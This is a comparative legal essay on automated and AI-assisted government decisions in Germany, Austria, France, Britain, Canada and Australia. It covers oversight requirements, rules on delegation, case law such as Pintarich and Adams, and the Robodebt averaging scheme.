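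The ITEG also gives people a free remedy called the "AI objection" (*KI-Rüge*) against decisions at the two higher levels. A human must review the decision within a month. If the objection succeeds, the decision counts as never having reached the person, and a human has to make a new one. A decision at these levels is void if it lacks a complete notice that AI was involved.

AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, welcomed the objection and the penalty of nullity in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung* (2021), written while the law was still a bill. But it criticised a definition that covered systems able to develop the parameters of their decisions without active intervention. It argued that most available systems do not do this, because people set their goals and check their results. The definition could therefore lead people to overestimate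 the systems and still miss many that matter. AlgorithmWatch also found nothing in the bill about who would check whether authorities had chosen the right level.

Hesse has a similar bill, introduced by the opposition Greens. It had not become law when the parliament's digital affairs committee dealt with it on 23 April 2026, according to the minutes (Hessischer Landtag, 2026). In the bill's printed version, published by the Hessischer Landtag, the Greens complain that police, tax offices and researchers already use AI without consistent democratic scrutiny. They then proposed changes to the bill (BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN, *Änderungsantrag*), including a duty to anonymise certain data where the bill had only required replacing names with codes.

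The bill would allow automation in the disputed case of settled practice. According to the NEGZ slides, it would permit fully automated decisions, except those involving discretion where the authority's use of that discretion is not yet settled. It would also create a public register of AI systems and copy Schleswig-Holstein's AI objection. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Hessischen Gesetzes zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Parycek and Schmidtke welcomed the bill as a basis for legally secure and responsible use of AI. The provision on settled practice is the bill's riskiest part, because the authority that wants to automate would presumably be the first to judge whether its own practice is settled.

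### Austria drops the official's approval

Austrian law has required an official to approve every written decision, and lawyers take this to mean a human being. A fully automated decision has therefore had no legal effect unless a special statute allowed it, as the law on Austria's broadcasting contribution did. Parliament has now created a general exception. The lower house, the National Council, passed it on 23 September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October against the votes of the opposition, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). It takes effect at the end of the day on which the government publishes it.

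The government's text, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert* (2026), lets the highest authority in a field decide by regulation which matters software may handle alone. If it has not done so, the authority responsible for the cases may choose them. A matter must be suitable given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The rules also cover some penal orders, so software may impose certain fines.

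The authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process. The phrase comes from the Constitutional Court's 1987 ruling on computer decisions, and the new section 18a translates it into four minimum requirements:

- the system is sufficiently traceable in technical terms;
- a competent authority has tested it and documented the test before use;
- the authority can intervene while it runs;
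- officials check its decisions continually.

According to the Parlament Österreich notes, these requirements depend on the type of system. The head of an authority can approve a program with fixed rules once, because its answer to every possible input is settled in advance. For a learning system, the authority must also be able to trace the training data and establish through testing that only legally relevant factors determine the results. A system that keeps developing its own methods while in use will usually be unacceptable. When a statute or a court ruling changes, the authority must test and approve the adapted system again.

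According to the notes, for a learning system to be "sufficiently traceable", the authority must have enough information to make a well-founded forecast of its results. The notes do not require that anyone be able to reconstruct the system's reasoning, because that would make learning systems practically unusable. The forecast standard is realistic but weaker, since someone can often predict what a colleague will decide without knowing whether the colleague's reasons are lawful.

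In Austria, people who receive an automated decision can object within two weeks. The objection cancels the decision even if it contained no error, and a human must make the new one. This rule is more generous than Schleswig-Holstein's, under which a human first decides whether the objection succeeds. But a family that receives €300 and objects because it believes it should have had €500 loses its claim to the €300 until an official decides again.

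Authorities have longer to revoke or amend an automated decision. They may do so for two months, though they must protect, as far as possible, rights that people have already acquired. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, told the National Council that this power undermined legal certainty. An earlier draft had offered two versions, with limits of six months and three months, so the government did make a concession to its critics.

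In *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) criticised that draft on behalf of the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works. They objected that ministers and authorities, rather than parliament, would choose which fields to automate, and that the terms "suitable" and "determining influence" were too vague to constrain them. They wanted the statute itself to exclude sensitive fields and thought asylum law was clearly unsuited to automated decisions. They also warned that people often cannot recognise a software error, let alone within two weeks.

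The draft included a right to refuse automated processing in advance, but the June bill does not. Kneidinger and Lohninger had welcomed the right but doubted that many people would use it, because waiting for an official would take longer. In an open letter against the later bill, Epicenter.works repeated its objection to choosing the fields by regulation. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, insisted that final responsibility must lie with a human being and not merely with "the authority".

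In its explanatory notes, the government answered the complaint that it had ignored the difference between fixed-rule and learning systems, but Section 18a itself sets the same four requirements for both. Veit Dengler, an independent member of parliament, regretted this in the final debate and would have preferred to permit only conventional automation for now. The criticism about parliament's role is the most serious, because a regulation can extend automation to a new field without a vote by elected members. Austria's economic chamber, the WKÖ (2026), expects the law to be used mainly for simple, standardised mass procedures, but the law is not limited to them.

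An authority can also break several of the new rules without automatically voiding its decision. If it never tested the system, or failed to publish that it was using one, the decision is unlawful but stands unless the person affected objects in time. Only a missing legal basis or electronic seal prevents the decision from coming into existence.

### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

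A French data protection act of 1978 prohibited administrative decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. In 2018, however, parliament allowed authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, to strike down the change. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that with self-learning algorithms the administration would not know which rules it had applied.

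The Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. It replied that the act only let the administration assess a person's situation through an algorithm "according to rules and criteria defined in advance". Officials could not use the algorithm to decide without a legal basis or to apply anything other than existing law, so they gave up none of their powers. The Council also relied on several safeguards.

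**Notice and explanation.** The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If the authority cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, for instance about national defence or the detection of offences, it may not rely on that algorithm alone. This rules out fully automated decisions by some systems that would be most useful to the state, such as a fraud detector that works only while its criteria are secret. The authority may still use such a detector to flag files for an inspector.

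A person can appeal to the administration, which may not base its answer on the algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

An algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it processes sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. Austria, however, allows such processing with the person's consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

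The authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. From this the Council drew its best-known conclusion, that an authority may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise the rules they apply "without the control and validation" of the authority responsible for them.

French student grants depend on family income and on points for such things as the distance between home and university. If a computer refuses a grant to a student in Lyon, she may learn the details listed in a 2017 decree: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, its parameters and their weighting in her case, and the operations it carried out. Mastery therefore requires the official to find out which version of the program ran on the day of the refusal, which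 income figure it received, how many points it gave her and which threshold she missed.

Somebody in the authority must understand the program well enough to notice a mistake, and must approve each change before it takes effect. The official need not be able to write the program. An answer such as "our supplier's system calculated this" would not be enough. A general leaflet would not be enough either, because the explanation has to cover what happened to this student.

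The Council, unlike section 35a, did not bar algorithms from discretionary decisions. French administrative courts have long allowed authorities to adopt guidelines for using their discretion, provided that officials can depart from them when an individual situation calls for it. A program that applies such guidelines without exception would have trouble meeting that condition, so the French and German positions are closer in practice than their texts suggest.

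### University admissions and later French cases

The French admissions platform Parcoursup shows why it matters whether a decision is fully automated. Its predecessor assigned students without human intervention, and in 2017 the data protection authority told the government to stop relying on the algorithm alone. Under Parcoursup, which began in 2018, committees at each university examine applications. Many used local algorithms to help rank candidates, and parliament exempted these from the usual transparency rules. Candidates could ask for the criteria and the reasons in their own case, but others could not see the algorithms. The students' union UNEF challenged the exemption.

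In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Constitutional Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It derived this right from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to call every public official to account. It still accepted the exemption, because the legislature wanted to protect the confidentiality of the committees' deliberations. The Council stressed that no university could base a decision on an algorithm alone, since a committee and then the head of the institution had to assess each candidate's merits.

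The decision added one condition, that after each admissions round every institution must publish the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. This helps journalists and unions more than candidates, who receive the general report only after the places have been filled. The decision also shows a problem with making safeguards depend on full automation. It allowed less transparency about the algorithm because a committee was involved, but outsiders need that transparency to find out how much the committee actually did.

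Parliament has since tightened the duty to give notice. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm, the same penalty as in Schleswig-Holstein. In other fields, French law has allowed software only to assist human decisions. Before the 2024 Olympics, parliament allowed cameras with algorithms at large events. The software could alert staff to things such as abandoned objects, but no individual decision or prosecution could be based on an alert alone. The Constitutional Council upheld the scheme in May 2023.

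More recent disputes concern systems that select people without formally deciding anything. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family benefits fund from scoring recipients to choose whom to investigate. The 2018 safeguards do little for these recipients, because an official normally makes the eventual decision about the benefit. In November 2024, the human rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, warned that human intervention in partly automated decisions is sometimes missing or inadequate.

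### Kind of decision or kind of algorithm?

| Rule | Discretion | Learning systems | Human decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Rules out full automation | No special conditions | Ordinary remedies |
| Germany, tax and social security | No express bar, but may be a reason to involve an official | No special conditions | Ordinary remedies |
| Austria, section 18a | Possible if the authority can fix its use in advance | Testing and a well-founded forecast of results; usually no self-development in use | Any objection within two weeks cancels the decision |
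| France, 2018 decision | No express bar, but the authority must set criteria in advance | The authority must be able to explain each case and validate changes | An appeal may not rest on the algorithm alone |

The German criterion is easier to apply because a lawyer can find the word "may" in a statute and rule out full automation without knowing anything about the software. The French criterion requires technical knowledge, but unlike section 35a, it addresses the danger that officials do not understand the software they have put into service.

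Suppose a statute requires the state to pay €1,000 to anyone whose home a flood has made uninhabitable, and a legal provision permits automation. A language model reads the applicants' letters and examines their photographs. Section 35a would allow it to decide alone, because the authority has no discretion and a court would review the meaning of "uninhabitable" in full. The section does not require anyone to test the model or explain its answers. Its drafters could reasonably assume that a decision without discretion would be simple, since the software of 2017 could hardly have handled any other kind. That assumption no longer holds, because language models can also handle complex decisions.

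There would be serious obstacles to using the same model under the French rules. The authority could hardly explain in detail why the model accepted one photograph as proof but not another, and a justification written by the model would not solve this problem. The system would also be processing health data if an applicant mentioned that damp had made her asthma worse. A form with fixed boxes can keep such data out, but a system that reads free text has to process a letter before it can detect health data in it.

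The ban on algorithms that revise their own rules, however, would probably not apply to the flood model. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before they release it, and the model does not change them as it answers. AlgorithmWatch objected to Schleswig-Holstein's definition on similar grounds. A lawyer who remembers only the Council's phrase about self-revision might therefore approve a system that does not meet the broader requirement of mastery.

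A fixed model can also behave differently from one month to the next. It may use documents that someone updates or notes stored from earlier cases, and its supplier may replace it with a new version under the same name. French authorities would have to control and validate all of these changes. An official can assess a change to an income limit by reading it before she approves it, but she could not assess a new version of a model by reading billions of altered parameters. She would have to test it on known cases, which the Austrian law expressly requires but the French decision does not mention.

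Germany's Section 35a is too strict in some simple cases. If a library "may" waive a €5 late fee and has published a short list of accepted reasons, a fixed-rule program could apply the list and send any other reason to a librarian. France would probably allow the program to grant the listed waivers by itself, but Section 35a would not, even though the program is far easier to understand than the flood model and a mistake would cost the borrower only €5.

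## Do common-law rules on delegation let software decide for a minister?

Whether a British minister or council has the legal power to let software make decisions depends mostly on common-law rules. Judges developed these rules case by case, with human officials in mind. The most important one comes from a wartime dispute over a factory.

### How an official's decision becomes the minister's

During the Second World War, an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works and Planning requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The regulations gave this power to the Commissioners of Works, headed by the minister, and Carltona argued that a commissioner should have decided personally. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", in a passage the UK Supreme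 Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). There had been thousands of requisitions, he reasoned, and the regulation could not have required ministers to consider each one themselves.

The Carltona principle takes its name from this case. In law, the official acts as the minister, or as the minister's "alter ego", rather than exercising a delegated power. Someone who delegates a power must normally keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably theirs, but the Bar Council's essay on the principle, *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, points out that this requirement does not apply to officials acting as the minister.

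The fiction rests on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament. Lord Greene thought that a minister who gave important work to an official too junior to do it competently would have to answer to Parliament, not the courts. Parliament is a weak check on any one requisition, since its members can't look into thousands of them. But when members do take up a case, the minister can send for the official and ask why he chose that factory.

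No minister answers for a council, so Anna Reed's council would need another source of authority to automate the decision on her housing benefit claim. The Local Government Act 1972 lets councils act through a committee, an officer or another local authority, and a computer is none of these. The council would have to argue that its head of housing decides Reed's claim and merely uses software to do so.

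### A detention order the minister never considered

In July 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. He tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. In 1974 a government lawyer advised that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland probably had to consider each detention himself. Adams learned of the advice only in 2009, after the government released old files. The Supreme Court quashed his convictions in May 2020 because a junior minister had signed the detention order and nothing showed that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case.

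The Court relied mainly on the wording of the legislation. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make a detention order if it appeared to him that someone was involved in terrorism. The next let either the Secretary of State or a junior minister sign the order. Lord Kerr, writing for all five judges, concluded that Parliament had deliberately separated deciding from signing. He added that the power was momentous because it could keep a person in custody indefinitely without trial, and that exercising it personally would not have overwhelmed Whitelaw. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order himself.

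Lord Kerr also made broader remarks that worried government lawyers. Officials had generally presumed that they could act for a minister unless a statute clearly ruled it out, as the barrister David Lock explained in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*. Lord Kerr doubted that the law includes this presumption. He provisionally thought that courts should consider the framework of the legislation, its language and the gravity of the consequences. The Bar Council essay objects that an official facing an urgent decision cannot tell how grave the consequences must be before the minister has to decide personally, so cautious officials will refer more and more decisions to the minister. Richard Ekins and Stephen Laws made a similar criticism for the think tank Policy Exchange.

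The legal scholar Paul Daly was calmer in *Escape from Carltona?* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020). He pointed out that clear statutory language could always displace the Carltona principle, and that Lord Kerr's remarks about presumptions were not binding. Daly is probably right that *Adams* changes little for routine work, but its attention to the gravity of a decision is important for software. If the law sometimes forbids even a junior minister, who also answers to Parliament, to take a grave decision for the Secretary of State, a court would hardly let a computer take it.

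The government wants to reverse the result. Its statement to the UK Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), called the Court's interpretation erroneous and proposed clauses that would treat junior ministers' detention orders as the Secretary of State's own. One effect would be to deny Adams compensation. Baroness Anderson, a government minister, acknowledged in *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) that the High Court had found an earlier attempt, in a 2023 Act, incompatible with the Convention. According to Westminster Brief's *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the government reintroduced the bill in May 2026, and the Commons committee stage is still ahead.

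The new clauses concern only these detention orders, so the uncertainty about other grave decisions would remain. In its statement, the government also wrongly said the order was unlawful because Whitelaw had not personally signed it. A junior minister was allowed to sign, but the Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the order himself. A department that lets software draft decisions for officials to sign could easily make the same mistake of looking only at who signed.

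### Can software act as the minister?

Lord Greene's practical argument seems to support letting software decide. A department that receives millions of applications is even less able to refer them to the minister than the wartime ministry was, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system just as for a team of clerks.

But older cases support Sales's warning against assuming that the principle covers automated systems. In *Oladehinde*, a deportation case, Lord Griffiths required the decision to come from "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility, and software has no seniority. The Australian legal scholar Will Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues more generally that public law by default makes a human being politically and socially responsible for statutory powers. Until automated systems meet the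 standards of public law, he thinks lawyers should be sceptical of claims that statutory powers can be automated.

Applying the principle to software would also relax the legal requirement for control where a department most needs it. Ministers need not supervise officials as closely as they would delegates, because the law treats officials as the minister. That is reasonable for people who have superiors, know that they must obey the law and can explain themselves when asked.

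Parliament has sometimes authorised automated decisions by statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. The section would be unnecessary if the Carltona principle already covered computers, although Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. Australia has similar provisions in many more statutes.

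Oliver Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, explains the difficulty through the history of the rule against delegation. In the 1940s, English judges adapted the rule to what they saw as the needs of a modern state. It was supposed to keep discretion with the person Parliament had chosen, to preserve political accountability, but in practice it made extensive delegation easy. Butler concludes that the rule faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

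Courts could safely be permissive about delegation while the work went to other officials, because the civil service trained and supervised them whether or not a judge insisted on it. Courts therefore never developed a real test of how much control is enough. If they now extend the same rule to algorithms, it will restrain very little, but if they refuse, they may cast doubt on systems that departments have used for years.

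### Policies, dictation and rubber stamps

A minister who has the power to use software must still exercise discretion properly. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry could give grants towards new industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company, holding that an authority with many applications to decide may adopt a rule as long as it stays willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say.

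A program that rejects every item under £25 would apply the same policy as the ministry, but it could not listen to a case for an exception. An authority can fix this by sending unusual applications to an official, if the program can recognise them, as a language model often can. Sales thought AI poorly suited "at the moment" to judgements such as whether someone is of good character. This part of his argument will weaken as models improve, but the rest is more durable. To listen in the sense of *British Oxygen*, the ministry must be prepared to depart from its policy. A model can do that only if someone has authorised it to make exceptions, and the ministry has then handed over the discretion that the statute gave the minister.

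In *Lavender*, also from 1970, a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused planning permission because his policy was to refuse it whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A minister may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the outcome. The nearest equivalent for software is an instruction to refuse every applicant whose risk score exceeds 80. An official still signs each refusal, but whoever designed the score has decided the case.

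In *Walsh*, reported in 1992, the Home Secretary acted, in Sales's words, as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice without making his own decision. This failure is harder to prove than the one in *Lavender* because it needs no written instruction. Officials may be free to disagree with the software but never do so. An applicant who suspects this would want to know how many recommendations each official approves in an hour and how often anyone has rejected one.

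Sales concludes from these cases that if a statute gives someone discretion, it may be unlawful to adopt a system that the person does not oversee. He says AI may have to remain an aid, for example by raising "red flags" for an official to examine. His test for meaningful oversight is close to the one in the data-protection regulator's draft guidance.

Sales also sets out a respectable argument on the other side. Courts increasingly regard consistent application of a policy as a virtue in itself, and a program would apply an instruction that a caseworker might forget. In *Mandalia*, an Indian student who wanted to extend his stay in Britain had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. A Home Office instruction told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence of this kind. His caseworker refused the application without asking, and in 2015 the Supreme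 Court held that the student was entitled to have his application decided under the published policy.

The argument has limits. The Supreme Court has described equal treatment as generally desirable but not as a free-standing principle of administrative law, and an older case forbids authorities to "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". *Mandalia* also supports full automation less than it might seem to. The student needed someone to notice a missing page and write to him. Software that reminded the caseworker to do this would have achieved the same consistency and left the decision with her.

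### Must a human mind reach the decision?

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 of it in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the debt with both men and entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. Celantano did not read the letter before the office posted it on 8 December.

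The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office still treated the question of waiving the interest as undecided. It refused a waiver in May 2015, and a year later it waived only a very small part of the interest.

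Pintarich went to court, where he argued that the office had used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter and could not use it again, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). Celantano testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. He could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

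In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached the conclusion it expressed. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but said the situation was unlikely to arise very often. They also refused to consider whether the letter had created a contract or a binding promise, because Pintarich had raised these arguments too late.

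Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought such situations would become common as officials relied more on automated systems. He wrote that the expected link between decisions and human mental processes "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In his view, a court should ask whether the agency had acted within its normal practices and whether outsiders would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest and had caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it, missing a mistake. Nobody would let that official disown the letter. Kerr also pointed out that the bank had lent money relying on the letter Celantano sent.

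In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) found the debate about what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system. Even a senior tax office official called the refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", and a later article took its title, *‘It is a bad look’*, from the remark.

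A rule that every decision needs a human mind mainly helps the agency, even though it sounds like a protection against machines. The best evidence of what an official was thinking is the official's own testimony. Pintarich lost hundreds of thousands of dollars because of the rule, while the agency that had chosen to send letters without reading them escaped the consequences. The rule could in principle help citizens too, since someone who received an automated penalty could argue that nobody had decided to impose it.

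Kerr's approach is better on this point, and it need not give software new powers, because an authority can be bound by what it sends out even if it had no right to leave the decision to a computer. Austria's Constitutional Court likewise required no mental process in its 1987 ruling on computer decisions. Australian legislation can also solve the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

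The Federal Court of Canada was satisfied with much less evidence of human thought in *Haghshenas* (2023). An immigration officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian man who wanted to start an elevator and escalator business in Canada, because the officer was not convinced that he would leave at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that the decision really came from Chinook, a program the immigration department uses to process applications, and he questioned its reliability.

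Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision, so the use of AI was irrelevant to whether the procedure had been fair. In his view, a court should ask whether the decision itself was reasonable, and doing anything else would "elevate process over substance". The immigration department maintains that Chinook contains no AI. It describes the program as a spreadsheet-based tool that shows officers information from several applications at once and helps them write their notes.

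If the department is right, the result in *Haghshenas* is easy to defend, because a spreadsheet does not decide anything. The reasoning is more troubling, because it would also apply to a program that recommended a refusal and supplied the reasons, if an officer still formally made the decision. A plausible refusal can pass a test of reasonableness even if the officer never thought about it. *Walsh* suggests that an English court should check whether the person who signed a decision exercised judgement, at least when there is evidence that nobody did.

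### A duty to find out whether the system works

Someone challenging an official decision in England may not need to prove that software made it. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI must find out enough about it to do so rationally. He draws this common-law duty from a dispute about grammar schools and would use it to fill a gap in data-protection law. That law's specific safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them.

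In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. This left it little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked two questions:

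- Had the education secretary asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead?
- Had he taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer it?

The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Huq argues that if an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

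One of the Home Office's AI tools summarises interviews with asylum seekers. When the department tested it, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines the department's tools at length. Under Huq's argument, a caseworker who refuses a claim because the summary contradicts the applicant's written statement would need some basis for trusting the summary, which reading the relevant page of the transcript would usually provide.

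A single caseworker cannot measure how often a system fails, or whether it does worse when an interpreter was present, so the department has to test for this and pass on the results. The duty to inquire is useful here because it can expose a failure by the department that the caseworker could not correct by taking more care. It also applies even if everyone agrees that the caseworker made the decision, so it avoids the questions about delegation.

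The duty's main weakness is that courts enforce it lightly. An authority largely chooses what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can cope, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about its reliability. His argument is persuasive for a system that nobody has tested, but less so for one that the department has tested badly, because a judge applying the ordinary standard may accept almost any evaluation that looks serious.

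An applicant also has to learn that software played a part and obtain the software's test results. In judicial review, courts ordinarily rely on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly, rather than ordering it to disclose documents. That duty is of little use to the applicant if the authority never asked how well its system worked.

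## What happens when Australian law treats a computer's output as an official's decision?

British courts have not settled whether software can act for a minister, but Australia's parliament has answered the question for many fields of government through deeming clauses, under which the law treats one thing as if it were another. If a computer program refuses someone a benefit under such a clause, the law treats the refusal as a decision by the head of the department, who may never have heard of the applicant.

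The clause for social security, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, dates from 2001. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, in fields that include migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Most systems in use apply fixed rules, such as a statutory formula for calculating a payment.

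### Inside a deeming clause

Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, provided the programs are under the minister's control. The section does not define control, so it does not settle how much a minister must understand about a program before relying on it.

Computer programs may do whatever the minister may or must do under certain parts of Australian migration law, and the minister can extend this to other provisions by legislative instrument, a kind of regulation. Unlike section 35a in Germany, the clause does not exclude discretionary decisions. A program's decision counts as the minister's own.

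Section 495B lets the minister replace a program's decision with one that is better for the applicant if an official certificate states that the program was not working correctly. But the minister has no duty to consider doing so, and the section does not help an applicant treated badly by a program that was working correctly. That applicant needs an ordinary appeal, if the law provides one. Schleswig-Holstein's statute, by contrast, covers some failures of systems that work as specified.

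Newer clauses tend to have more conditions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the federal drafting office wrote for departments that want new legislation, advises that a computer needs express authority to make a decision under a statute. It also requires the law to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Yet its list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" where a public body has its own legal personality. Such a body could apparently answer for its own software without the statute nominating any human.

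The note warns that Senate committees will look for programs that fetter discretion. In earlier guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) suggested that departments consider not letting software perform some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. It also recommended a duty to tell people when a program had decided their case.

### Is the official's decision a fiction?

Deeming clauses work well if the purpose of requiring a human officeholder is to make someone answerable for each decision. A court knows whose decision it is reviewing, and the agency cannot disown the program's output on the ground that no official made a decision, which is how the tax office disowned its letter to Joseph Pintarich. But if the purpose is to have a person consider the case, the clause removes the requirement, because it counts the output as an official's decision even when no official has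 considered the case.

Bateman, who has been sceptical about automating statutory powers since 2019, found that public law expects a responsible human, clear reasons, and a decision-maker who can understand complicated legal texts and respond to changing circumstances. A deeming clause supplies only the responsible human. It can make a program's refusal the secretary's decision, but it does not help the program interpret the law or explain the result. Language models have weakened Bateman's point about understanding, though most Australian agencies do not use them to make decisions.

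The government's 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, extended the fiction that a computer's output is an official's decision. According to Barlow's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, the bill explicitly allowed automation where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed in August amid denials about automation.

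Treating a computer as if it had formed a state of mind has a practical purpose, though it sounds absurd. Many statutes allow an official to act only if "satisfied" that some condition holds, and a computer program is not satisfied of anything. But legislatures use this wording so that someone will weigh the evidence before acting. If the law treats an official as satisfied when a program made the decision, nobody may have weighed the evidence.

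### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the two sets of figures and raised debts based on averaged income, as the law firm Hall and Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* describes. If the figures differed and the recipient provided no other evidence, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

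Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight as a shop assistant in the second half. A simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She claims the full amount for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income, and stops when she finds work.

1. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
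2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. On that income, her benefit would have been A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50.
4. The system concludes that she received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850.

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are constant, but the earnings of people who move on and off benefits usually vary.

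Centrelink began testing the scheme in 2015 and expanded it nationally in 2016. Its staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. By late 2016 the system was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

Deanna Amato of Melbourne challenged a demand for about A$2,750. When officials finally obtained her pay records, they found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not establish her debt. A deeming clause would not have helped the government, because treating a computer's decision as the secretary's does not establish that a debt exists.

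When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, dropped the remaining claims and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million after new evidence emerged, and in September 2026 parliament passed a law to facilitate that settlement, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

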